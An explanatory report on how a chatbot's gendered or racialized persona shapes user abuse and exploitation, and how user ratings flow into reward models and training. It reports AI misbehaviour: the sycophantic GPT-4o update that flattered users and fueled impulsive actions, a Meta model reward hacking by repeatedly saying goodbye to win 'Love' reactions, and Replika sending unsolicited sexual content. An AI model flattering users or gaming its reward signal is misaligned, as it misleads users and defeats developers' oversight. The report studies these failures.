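*Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier evidence that people who abuse a genderless agent sometimes start treating it as female while they do so. A researcher who relied on users' words to decide which bots seemed female would then find a link between femininity and abuse even if no persona had provoked the abuse.

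*ConvAbuse* is larger and has better labels. The messages came from three systems:

| System | Gender cues | What it did | Period | Labels marking abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana | Female name and voice | Open-ended spoken chat with Alexa users in the US | 2017–2018 | 27.2% |
| ELIZA | Female-sounding name | Typed conversation in the manner of a psychotherapist | 2002–2007 | 21.2% |
| CarbonBot | None | Persuaded people on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets for flights | 2019–2020 | 6.7% |

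Sexual harassment made up 39.65% of the abuse, sexism 19.44% and attacks on the system's intelligence 12.41%. Users directed 92% of the abuse at the system itself, whereas people on Twitter mostly abuse third parties. The students rated only 17% of the sexist messages as mild, compared with 53% of the attacks on intelligence.

Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than either of the other systems, which received more attacks on their intelligence. Cercas Curry and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier research on female chatbots. ELIZA also has a female-sounding name, so they suggest that a name alone may not trigger strong gender stereotypes.

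The comparison can't isolate gender, because almost everything else differed too. Alana's users were talking aloud to a device and could bring up any subject, while CarbonBot's were typing to a bot built to sell them something. ELIZA's conversations were over a decade older. Bored people who ask a speaker to chat may be more likely to make sexual remarks than people thinking about their flights, whatever voice answers them. The overall percentages aren't comparable either, because the researchers picked many of the Alana and ELIZA messages for their offensive words but labeled every CarbonBot message. A fairer test would give Alana a man's voice in a random half of its conversations.

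Users may abuse a chatbot more if it seems human, as well as if it seems female. An analysis of 283 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot for casual conversation, found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments when the bot behaved in a more humanlike way. The analysis was observational, and a chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user has just typed, so provocative messages could have led to the more humanlike replies. If humanlikeness does invite abuse, part of the difference between Alana and CarbonBot could come from Alana having a voice at all.

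Deployed systems are also hard to compare because they can attract different users. In the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, the share of conversations in which users harassed the model ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of this difference appeared in users' opening messages, before the model had replied, so the most abused models were attracting different users, or users who had come to test them with hostile prompts, rather than provoking ordinary users. The study didn't compare personas, but the same could easily happen with them. An app that advertises a flirtatious woman may attract people who want to make sexual remarks, and a comparison using its logs would then overestimate the persona's effect on everyone else.

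### Racialized robots and avatars

Strait and colleagues studied whether people write differently about robots depending on the race the robots appear to be. They collected 328 YouTube comments on videos of three very humanlike female robots: Bina48 (who looks Black), Nadine (white) and Yangyang (Asian). Six research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis marked a comment as dehumanizing if it was sexually objectifying, drew on racial stereotypes or expressed hostility. They marked 42% of the comments about Bina48, 36% of those about Yangyang and 18% of those about Nadine.

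The researchers also checked whether YouTube users treat women the same way. Dehumanizing comments made up 11% of those on videos of Beyoncé Knowles, 17% for Liu Wen and 13% for Cameron Diaz. Viewers dehumanized all three robots more often than the corresponding women, and the difference was largest for Bina48. But Strait and colleagues acknowledge that these women are celebrities, and that fans who watch their videos are likely to be kinder than most commenters.

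The study used one robot per group, so the racial difference could be due to the particular robots or videos. Its definition of dehumanizing comments also contributes to the difference, because it includes racial stereotypes, which viewers have fewer occasions to use about a white robot. The commenters were also watching the robots rather than using them. The study is good evidence that people will direct racist and sexual remarks at a racialized machine, but weaker evidence about how much race increases the total number of dehumanizing comments.

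Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports mixed findings from other research on robots. In a 2018 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot figures that might be armed. They showed the same bias against dark-skinned robots as against Black people. The bias disappeared when the researchers added a brown robot in a follow-up. A 2022 study by Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban found that skin tone had little influence on how people stereotyped a humanoid robot.

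There is much less evidence on racialized assistants. Racism made up under 5% of the abuse in *ConvAbuse*, and users mostly directed it at third parties, but the researchers don't describe any of the three systems as racialized. *A tech lab has put its latest AI service avatar online* (Frances-White, 2026), a newspaper-style column, describes prolonged taunting and humiliation of "Emma", an avatar that presents as a Black woman and that Nuance Labs had opened to public testing. The episode shows what can happen to such a persona, but without a comparison it can't establish that users would have treated a white or male avatar better.

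### Abuse of current assistants and companions

A third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbot, according to a report covered in Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал says in *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) that the researchers analyzed 8 million messages to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026.

A third of users can have sent abuse even if only 0.9% of messages are abusive. If every message had an independent 0.9% chance of being abusive, a third of users would have sent at least one abusive message by their 45th. In practice, it would take more messages to reach a third, because some people are much more abusive than others.

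NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that men used 33% more derogatory language than women. If men and women chose different voices, this difference between users could be mistaken for a difference between personas, as with ratings.

Companion apps complicate the definition of harassment because some of them sell sexual conversation. The voice company ElevenLabs offers ready-made voices in categories such as "flirty" and "submissive", according to *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*. Listeners in that study more often chose submissive adjectives for the female voices and dominant ones for the male voices. A sexual message to such a persona may be an intended use of the product, whereas the same message to the airline's assistant would be harassment.

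Sometimes the chatbot starts the sexual exchange. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes users who complained that the companion Replika had sent them unsolicited sexual content and flirted aggressively. A count of sexual words in Replika's logs would therefore not separate users who harassed the bot from users who were reacting to it.

Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic would ban sustained, needless abuse of its models from November 12. The ban applies only in extreme cases, so most ordinary insults should still appear in the company's logs.

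### Do people exploit female-labeled AI more?

Researchers can rarely tell from logs whether a user was exploiting an assistant or had misunderstood it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) instead used a game in which they could ask players what they expected their partner to do.

The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, played for points worth real money. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 70 points, and if both defect, each gets 30. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets the lowest score of all. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

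Participants could defect out of greed or caution, so the researchers also asked each one to predict the partner's choice. Those who defected even though they expected cooperation were exploiting the partner, while those who defected because they expected the partner to defect were acting out of distrust.

The 402 participants, all from the UK, played one round with each of eight partners. A label described each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants were told that the bots had learned by playing and had then picked a gender. The partners were fictitious, and a computer made all their choices at random.

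The table gives the share of participants who cooperated with each kind of partner. The last column is the share of all rounds in which participants exploited the partner, calculated from the paper's percentages for human and AI partners combined.

| Partner's label | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Exploited partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 20% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 11% |
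| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 22% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 19% |

Participants cooperated most with female-labeled partners and least with male-labeled ones, whether the partner was supposedly human or AI. Exploitation accounted for 48.6% of defections against female-labeled partners, but only 18.4% of defections against male-labeled partners, with distrust accounting for the rest.

Participants exploited male-labeled partners least, and non-binary partners slightly more often than female ones, so the result doesn't show a special willingness to exploit women. The difference between the male and female labels comes entirely from what participants expected. They predicted that 73% of female-labeled partners would cooperate, but only 40% of male-labeled ones. Among the partners they expected to cooperate, they exploited about 28% of each. They seem to have been equally willing to exploit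 men and women they thought would cooperate.

A company may care more about whether users exploit a persona than about why they do it. If users expect a female persona to be more accommodating, more of them may try to exploit it, even if they have nothing against women.

Participants exploited AI partners more than human ones, in about 21% of rounds compared with 15%. Men accounted for most of the difference in cooperation. They cooperated in 47.9% of their choices with humans but only 42.7% of those with AI, while women cooperated with both at almost the same rate.

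The evidence that AI makes the gender pattern worse is weaker. People cooperated significantly less with an AI than with a human only under the female label (p = .038). That was one of four such comparisons, and the chance that at least one of them would be significant by luck is almost one in five. The paper's summary also states that participants distrusted male-labeled AI more than male-labeled humans, but its results describe distrust as most common toward male-labeled humans. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025) more cautiously calls the levels comparable.

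A one-round game is also quite different from a conversation with an assistant. The participants had no relationship to protect, and a bot has no use for the money they kept from it. Bazazi and colleagues didn't test the closest everyday case, which is an assistant that can grant something valuable, such as a refund, without checking the user's claim.

### How people react when an assistant resists abuse

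An assistant's reply to abuse affects what the user does next, and therefore what ends up in the log. Cercas Curry and Rieser sent typical abusive messages to Alexa, Siri and other chatbots, then asked crowd workers to rate how appropriate the replies would be in a workplace.

On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusals scored highest, averaging 0.480. Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) scored lowest. The gap between polite refusals and flirting is about 0.7 standard deviations, much larger than most gaps between personas. Men and women gave similar ratings, but raters aged 45 and over disliked jokes far more than younger raters did. After a sexual demand, raters preferred an evasive answer to a direct refusal.

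The low score for flirting partly reflects which raters were kept. To exclude careless workers, the researchers removed anyone who gave high ratings to most replies from sexual chatbots. That would also have removed people who sincerely enjoyed such replies, and they may resemble the users who send sexual messages. The remaining raters, like Leisten and Rieser's, were judging conversations they had not taken part in.

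*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) studies real users who said offensive things to the researchers' chatbot. The bot took part in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Alexa users talk to university teams' bots. For three months in 2020, it answered each offensive remark with one of several kinds of reply. The table gives the main results.

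| Reply | Conversations with another offense | Turns until the end, if there was no further offense |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 92% | 1.1 |
| Asking why the user said it | 95% | 1.1 |
| Polite refusal and a new topic | 47% | 13.5 |
| Objecting to the remark and a new topic | 47% | 12.3 |
| Sympathizing and a new topic | 43% | 13.1 |

A refusal such as "I'd rather not talk about that" did almost nothing by itself to stop users from offending again, although bystanders had considered polite refusals the most appropriate reply. Adding a question such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" halved the share of users who offended again, probably because it gave them something else to respond to. When both replies came with a new topic, telling users that their remark was inappropriate worked no better than simply refusing.

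Li and colleagues warn that changing the subject could teach people that harassment has no consequences, particularly because Alexa has a female voice by default and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. They didn't test a male voice, so their experiment doesn't show whether users would have accepted the change of subject more readily from one.

In Zeng and colleagues' logs, users were more likely to be hostile immediately after the assistant apologized, even when it had not refused anything. But the models that apologized most received less hostility overall. Assistants tend to apologize when something has gone wrong, so the mistake may cause both the apology and the hostility. Anyone comparing a deferential persona with a blunt one would need to make sure both made the same mistakes.

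### The traces an abusive session leaves

Insults are the most direct evidence of abuse, and their timing helps explain them. Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts cluster in the opening message, while insults and threats build up over a session. Later insults are more likely to reflect frustration with the answers, but hostility in the first message can't be a reaction to anything the assistant said. If a company assigned voices at random and users heard them before speaking, a difference in first-message abuse between voices would have to come from the voices.

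Low ratings are a less reliable sign of abuse. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that messages that led to negative feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones in one large collection of conversations, but not significantly more toxic in another. Apparently, many abusive users don't complain about the reply, and many dissatisfied users stay polite.

Abuse would also have to be common to move an average rating much. Suppose abuse occurs in 2% of sessions with the airline's female voice and 1% of sessions with its male voice. If 65% of ordinary sessions and 20% of abusive ones get a thumbs up, the female voice averages 64.1% and the male voice 64.6%. Abuse at that rate could explain only a small part of the airline's six-point gap. But two-thirds of abusive sessions would involve the female voice, so most ratings of how the assistant handles abuse would be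 for that voice. Researchers sometimes remove such sessions before analysis, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) did with explicit and adversarial conversations.

A long conversation can mean that the user kept harassing the bot or that the bot successfully changed the subject. Li and colleagues recorded 49,511 offensive remarks in 13,276 conversations, an average of almost four each. A company that counts messages as a sign of engagement would score a persistent harasser as an engaged user.

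Abrupt exits are just as ambiguous. The few users who didn't offend again after a bare refusal left almost immediately, and the log shows the same short session whether they were embarrassed, bored or annoyed that the bot wouldn't play along.

Exploitation may leave no sign of trouble. A customer who lies to get a refund can be polite throughout, press thumbs up and come back the next month, and the airline would then record a satisfied user and a successful conversation.

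## How user feedback from deployed assistants enters training

Suppose one of the airline's customers hears the refund answer in a woman's voice and presses thumbs down. Before that click can change the assistant, the airline has to store it, select it for training, use it to train a reward model, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. The voice may have caused the click, but information about the voice can be lost at any of these steps.

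### What companies store with a rating

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they may train on user ratings. When a user rates a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic stores the whole conversation containing a rated reply for up to five years and may train on it (Anthropic, *Is my data used for model training?*).

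Meta has published two papers, described below, about training on users' reactions. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's privacy policy also lists feedback among the data it collects from AI conversations. The evidence on Google is weaker. In a March 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google listed feedback among the data it keeps with conversations that human reviewers have read, but a company can keep ratings without training on them.

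Ratings given inside another company's product may never reach the model's developer. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so if the airline had built its assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI wouldn't train on the thumbs-down unless the airline chose to share it. The airline could still use it to train its own model.

A persona written as text is often stored with the rating. Anthropic stores any custom style or preferences with the rated conversation, which would include an instruction to write like a cheerful grandmother. For business products it may also store the model settings, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*. Anthropic removes the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes it harder to tell whether a persona's low ratings came from many users or a few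 harsh ones.

Training data is more likely to omit a persona when it is spoken than when it is written. OpenAI keeps audio from its newer voice modes for 30 days, but by default only the transcript can enter training. ChatGPT's preset personalities don't apply to Live, its newest voice mode, so the voice is the main persona cue there. The transcript doesn't record that voice. OpenAI could keep this information by storing the name of the chosen voice with each rating, but its help page on voice doesn't mention whether it does.

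Some companies keep more audio. Meta stores recordings from its AI glasses by default to improve its products. According to Mistral AI's *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*, the company may train on voice messages from users of its free and individual paid plans unless they opt out. But Mistral's policy covers what users say, and Meta mentions using its recordings for speech recognition. A recording of the airline customer's question would reveal the customer's accent but nothing about the assistant's voice.

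### From the log to a changed model

Companies filter the stored conversations before training. Anthropic uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*, and many developers also remove unsafe or repetitive conversations. Filtering can unintentionally change the mix of personas in the data. If users abuse the airline's female voice more often and the airline discards abusive sessions, it will discard more of that voice's ratings.

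The thumbs-down then becomes a label for the reward model to predict, usually 0 for a bad reply and 1 for a good one. If the transcript identifies the voice, the reward model can learn to predict lower ratings for one voice than for the other. Otherwise, the same refund answer appears many times with different labels, as if customers disagreed about the answer itself.

Developers can also infer labels from the messages of users who never press a rating button. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on how satisfied users seemed in their next message. "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" counts as positive. "Okay, next question" counts as neutral, but the language model that assigns the labels may then raise or lower the score based on its own assessment of the assistant's reply, so some of this feedback comes from a model rather than from users.

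During optimization, the policy writes new replies to stored prompts, and these replies are scored. The persona is present at this stage only if the prompts contain it, for example as instructions to play a character.

Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. Thumbs-up rates and usage then help decide which model everyone gets, so user feedback influences the result a second time. If users are assigned at random, both models will speak in about the same mix of voices, and a general dislike of one voice won't favor either model. But an overall average could hide that the new model does better than the old one in the man's voice and worse in the woman's.

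### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and given it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also noted that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable replies.

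This was OpenAI's early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report on a version trained without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The episode is good evidence that a systematic preference in users' ratings can contribute to a change in a widely used model. But OpenAI didn't discuss voices or personas, so the episode doesn't show that a rating gap between personas has had this effect.

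In the live test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A company that uses ratings both to train an assistant and to check the result is unlikely to notice a fault that users reward. If the airline's customers preferred a female assistant that gave in to them, training could make it more compliant, and the higher ratings in the live test would look like an improvement.

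### Meta's reward for "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail how reactions can change a model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it was associated with users coming back. Users whose share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

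They trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart:

P[Love] = P(s = 1 | c, y)

Here c is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and s is 1 if the user added a heart and 0 otherwise. Training minimized the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −[s log P[Love] + (1 − s) log(1 − P[Love])]

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to replies that got a heart and a low one to those that didn't. For a reply that got a heart, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and 0.2 gives 1.61. A reply the user liked but didn't react to counts as 0, the same as a bad one.

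The training set had a million examples, and hearts were overrepresented to make up 10% of the labels. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and the label. Han and colleagues don't list a voice or persona among the inputs, so P[Love] could learn about a persona only from the text.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three, but the weight on P[Love] differed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

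| Weight on P[Love] | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is only from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

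The models also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user was typing gibberish. Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model had learned to produce a sign of user satisfaction without satisfying users, a failure known as reward hacking. P[Love] still predicted users' behavior very well. Across ten earlier model versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

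A persona's popularity could affect training through the text of its conversations. In Fadaei and colleagues' experiment, chatbots prompted to seem feminine used words such as "sweetie". If users gave more hearts to a persona that used such words, a reward model could learn to favor the words, and the policy might then use them with other personas. Han and colleagues didn't test this, but their "bye" result is a close parallel.

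P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem. The airline's refund answer could lose points for the same reason, whichever voice gave it.

### Meta's user-made characters

Social chat apps are a more direct test because the persona is part of the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions of these models between January 2024 and April 2025, and released the last eight after the product's public launch.

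The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies. The team also trained user-signal models, each of which predicted one user reaction to a reply: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, or a written comment.

These models receive the persona, since their input consists of the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation history. They could therefore learn that users tend to reward a certain kind of character, whatever the character says. The input that Nie and colleagues describe doesn't include a portrait or a voice.

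The team capped each character at 3% of the conversations selected for training. This stops one popular character from dominating, but it doesn't limit a popular type of character. Thirty flirtatious female characters at 3% each could still make up 90% of the data.

Nie and colleagues concluded that the user-signal models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because the policy could exploit their biases. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs up only to the final answer, so the models learned to favor long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little on the latest reply.

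The bias most relevant to personas came from the type of conversation, because the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic role-play are positive, but only 60% in image generation. A reward model could predict ratings fairly well by giving every romantic reply 0.9 and every image reply 0.6, without learning anything about quality. A policy trained on these scores could then earn more reward by making other conversations more romantic. Since the reward model's input includes the character's instructions, it could also predict ratings from the persona instead of the quality of the reply.

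A reward model scored replies from the team's twelfth version higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations, but in only 43.7% of those based on internal ones. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had fitted this version too closely to the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

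The team still used the user signals to help choose training examples. In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score passes a threshold. The team also used the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up to rank the replies. Giving every reply from a character the same bonus doesn't change the ranking, but if the bonus also counted toward the threshold, more of that character's replies would enter the training data.

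A similar problem did occur when the team looked for difficult prompts. It first chose prompts whose replies had the lowest average reward scores, but longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty. This overrepresented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. The team switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score, since adding the same bonus or penalty to every reply doesn't change that variation.

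Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long tests. But the annotators' preferences were the main reward, so these gains don't show how much the user signals helped. Continued use is also an ambiguous measure of success, because if a user kept harassing one of Meta's characters, the character's earlier replies would count as successes unless a safety filter had removed the conversation.

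The evidence from Meta's two teams is mostly consistent. Both found that users tend to react at the end of conversations and that models can exploit this. Han and colleagues used reactions directly as a reward but limited the damage by giving it a small weight, while Nie and colleagues kept that reward out of reinforcement learning.

### Is user feedback too noisy to learn from?

Researchers also disagree about how much models can learn from what users write after a reply, such as a complaint or thanks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* argues that these messages are a noisy training signal. Its researchers trained two small models to imitate replies that users had praised and avoid those they had criticized. One model improved, though sometimes only slightly. The other hardly changed on short questions and got worse on long, complex ones.

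They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticized replies using the complaints, and trained the small models on the rewrites. This gave better scores on short questions in three of four cases than training on answers the stronger model wrote from scratch, but worse scores on complex questions in all four. Praise could be misleading too, because some users praised a model for agreeing to a harmful request.

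Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that user feedback was informative and that the usual way of evaluating it was at fault. They asked a larger and a smaller model to revise flawed replies, with or without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge often failed to prefer it, choosing it just 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions.

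The figures for real conversations are less convincing than they look. "Fixed" meant that a judge model rated the revision as having addressed the complaint. Addressing a complaint is much easier for a model that was shown it, even if the complaint is mistaken. Human checkers agreed only weakly with the judge model's ratings. The researchers had also excluded about half of the complaints as matters of personal preference, such as wanting a vegan recipe.

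Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors is stronger because they knew the right answers. A full explanation of the error raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. Telling the model only that the reply was wrong, the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, added 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. But every reply in this experiment was wrong, whereas an airline customer can press thumbs down on a correct answer. The researchers also tested revisions of individual replies and did not train a model on the feedback.

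In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In customer-service tasks, including airline bookings, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right changes, so 80% of the attempts the models learned from were failures that the customer had thanked them for. In a separate online shopping task, models whose training data included more failures performed worse. The exact numbers depend on how polite the simulated users were, but real customers often can't check an agent's work either.

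These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A written complaint can identify what a model needs to fix, while a thumbs-down gives much less information, and both are limited by what the user could see. But feedback can be informative on average and still be biased. Random errors tend to average out as a company collects more ratings, but a consistent rating gap between two voices does not. A million ratings would let the airline measure that gap more precisely without removing it.

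## When a rating gap changes what the model learns

A rating gap that never averages out can still leave the trained model unchanged, because many training methods use only the differences between replies. To work out when the gap matters, it helps to split a rating into parts:

s = q + b(persona) + c(persona, reply) + noise

Here s is the rating and q is the quality of the reply, regardless of persona. The rating gap, b, is the amount a persona gains or loses on every reply. The persona-by-conduct interaction, c, is the extra gain or loss when a particular persona gives a particular reply. Noise covers everything else, such as the customer's mood. Any gain or loss that is the same on every reply belongs in b, so only differences in c between replies matter. For thumbs up and down, s can stand for the chance of a thumbs up.

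### When the gap cancels out

Pairwise feedback on a single persona removes b. If the airline's assistant offers a customer two answers in the same female voice and asks which is better, a dislike of the voice lowers both equally. Subtracting one rating from the other leaves

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (c₁ − c₂) + noise

The airline could pool such choices from all its voices without recording which voice each customer heard, and b would still cancel out, because both answers in each comparison come in the same voice. But b does affect the comparison if the two answers come in different voices, which can happen when a company builds its pairs from separate ratings by different customers.

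An experiment on reward models fits this prediction. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on pairs of Reddit comments giving legal advice, counting the comment with more upvotes as the better one. The model picked the better comment 79% of the time. The researchers then put a short statement such as "I am a woman." in front of the comments. When only the worse comment began with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. When both comments began with the same statement, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, but accuracy is an average, so it could hide interactions that helped some comments and hurt others.

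Training methods that compare several replies to the same prompt also remove b. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), for example, the policy writes a group of replies, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose three replies from one of Meta's characters score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If users dislike the character and the reward model takes 0.4 off each score, the scores become 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The average drops to 0.1, so every score is as far from it as before. Nie and colleagues had a commercial reason to use GRPO, since it increased one measure of engagement by 1.52% compared with a pairwise method.

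Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the general case. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually aims for high reward while penalizing the policy for moving away from the model it started as. In the ideal outcome, the policy gives reply y with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting probability, r(y) is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b to every reward multiplies the top of the fraction by e^(b/λ), but it multiplies Z by the same factor, so no probability changes.

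This protection disappears if a company compares ratings across personas. Suppose the airline trains its assistant to imitate the 10,000 highest-rated replies in its logs, and customers rate the female voice 0.4 stars lower. A reply in that voice would have to be 0.4 stars better than one in the male voice to qualify. The assistant would then learn mainly from replies in the male voice and pick up any style that was more common in them.

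### When the company pools single ratings

Thumbs and star ratings score one reply at a time, so b does not cancel out as it can in a comparison. Even a reward model that receives only transcripts can link b to a style of reply if one voice uses that style more than the other. This could happen if a company made its female character softer out of habit, as Brennan and Cheong warned, or if customers brought different problems to different voices.

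*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but isn't in the reward model's input. It shows that a model fitted to ratings by least squares, a standard method for numerical scores, learns the average over the hidden context. For each style, the model would therefore learn the true quality plus b times the share of that style's ratings given to the female voice.

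Suppose the female voice loses 0.4 stars on everything (b = −0.4), and gives 30% of the firm replies and 70% of the soft ones. On average, firm replies lose 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 stars and soft replies lose 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Relative to soft replies, firm ones gain

b × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.4 × −0.4 = 0.16 stars

even though no customer preferred firmness. If soft replies were really worth 4.1 stars and firm ones 4.0, the reward model would learn values of 3.82 and 3.88. Training would then make the assistant firmer in both voices, which is the wrong direction.

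The error does not arise if each voice accounts for the same share of firm replies as of soft ones. The reward model can also avoid it if its input includes the voice and its training data contains enough firm and soft replies in each voice. But if the voice almost determines the style, the model may still confuse the two, much as the user-signal models of Nie and colleagues learned to recognize the type of conversation instead of judging quality.

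A gap of 0.4 stars is large compared with the gaps in most voice experiments. With the same shares, the 0.10-point gap between Goodman's two younger voices would give firm replies an advantage of 0.04 points. Goodman's average gender gap of 0.02 points would give them an advantage of less than 0.01. The airline's six-point gap in thumbs-up ratings would produce an error of 2.4 percentage points. Errors this small would change which style the reward model scores higher only if the two styles were nearly equal in quality.

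The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on Love reactions could make this kind of error. During training, they used it to choose the best of four replies to each prompt. A constant b would not affect that choice, but an error that the reward model had already learned for a style could, because the four replies can differ in style.

### When the model can choose its own persona

In the cases so far, the company sets the persona before the policy writes a reply. If the policy can choose its own name or switch register, the persona becomes part of the reply. Two replies to the same prompt can then have different values of b, and training favors the persona that users prefer.

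With b = −0.4 for a female persona and λ = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of a male persona by e^(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4. A policy that initially presented as male half the time would end up doing so 88% of the time, with no improvement in its answers.

Companies usually set the name and voice, but training can always change the model's wording to some extent. A character meant to write in African American English could drift toward standard English while keeping its name and portrait.

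Some reward models would encourage that drift. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 popular reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software to translate the texts into African American English. All 17 models scored the standard-English replies higher than the translated ones, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in African American English. The models also picked the better reply less often when the texts were in African American English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

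Clumsy translation may explain part of this. In an earlier test of part of the software, students who spoke the dialect rated its translations 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, most of these texts were tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

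The models may also have been unfamiliar with the dialect, which is rare in their training data. Mire and colleagues didn't use ratings from an assistant's users or train a policy. Their results show that reward models can penalize a dialect, but not that the models learned to do so from users' ratings.

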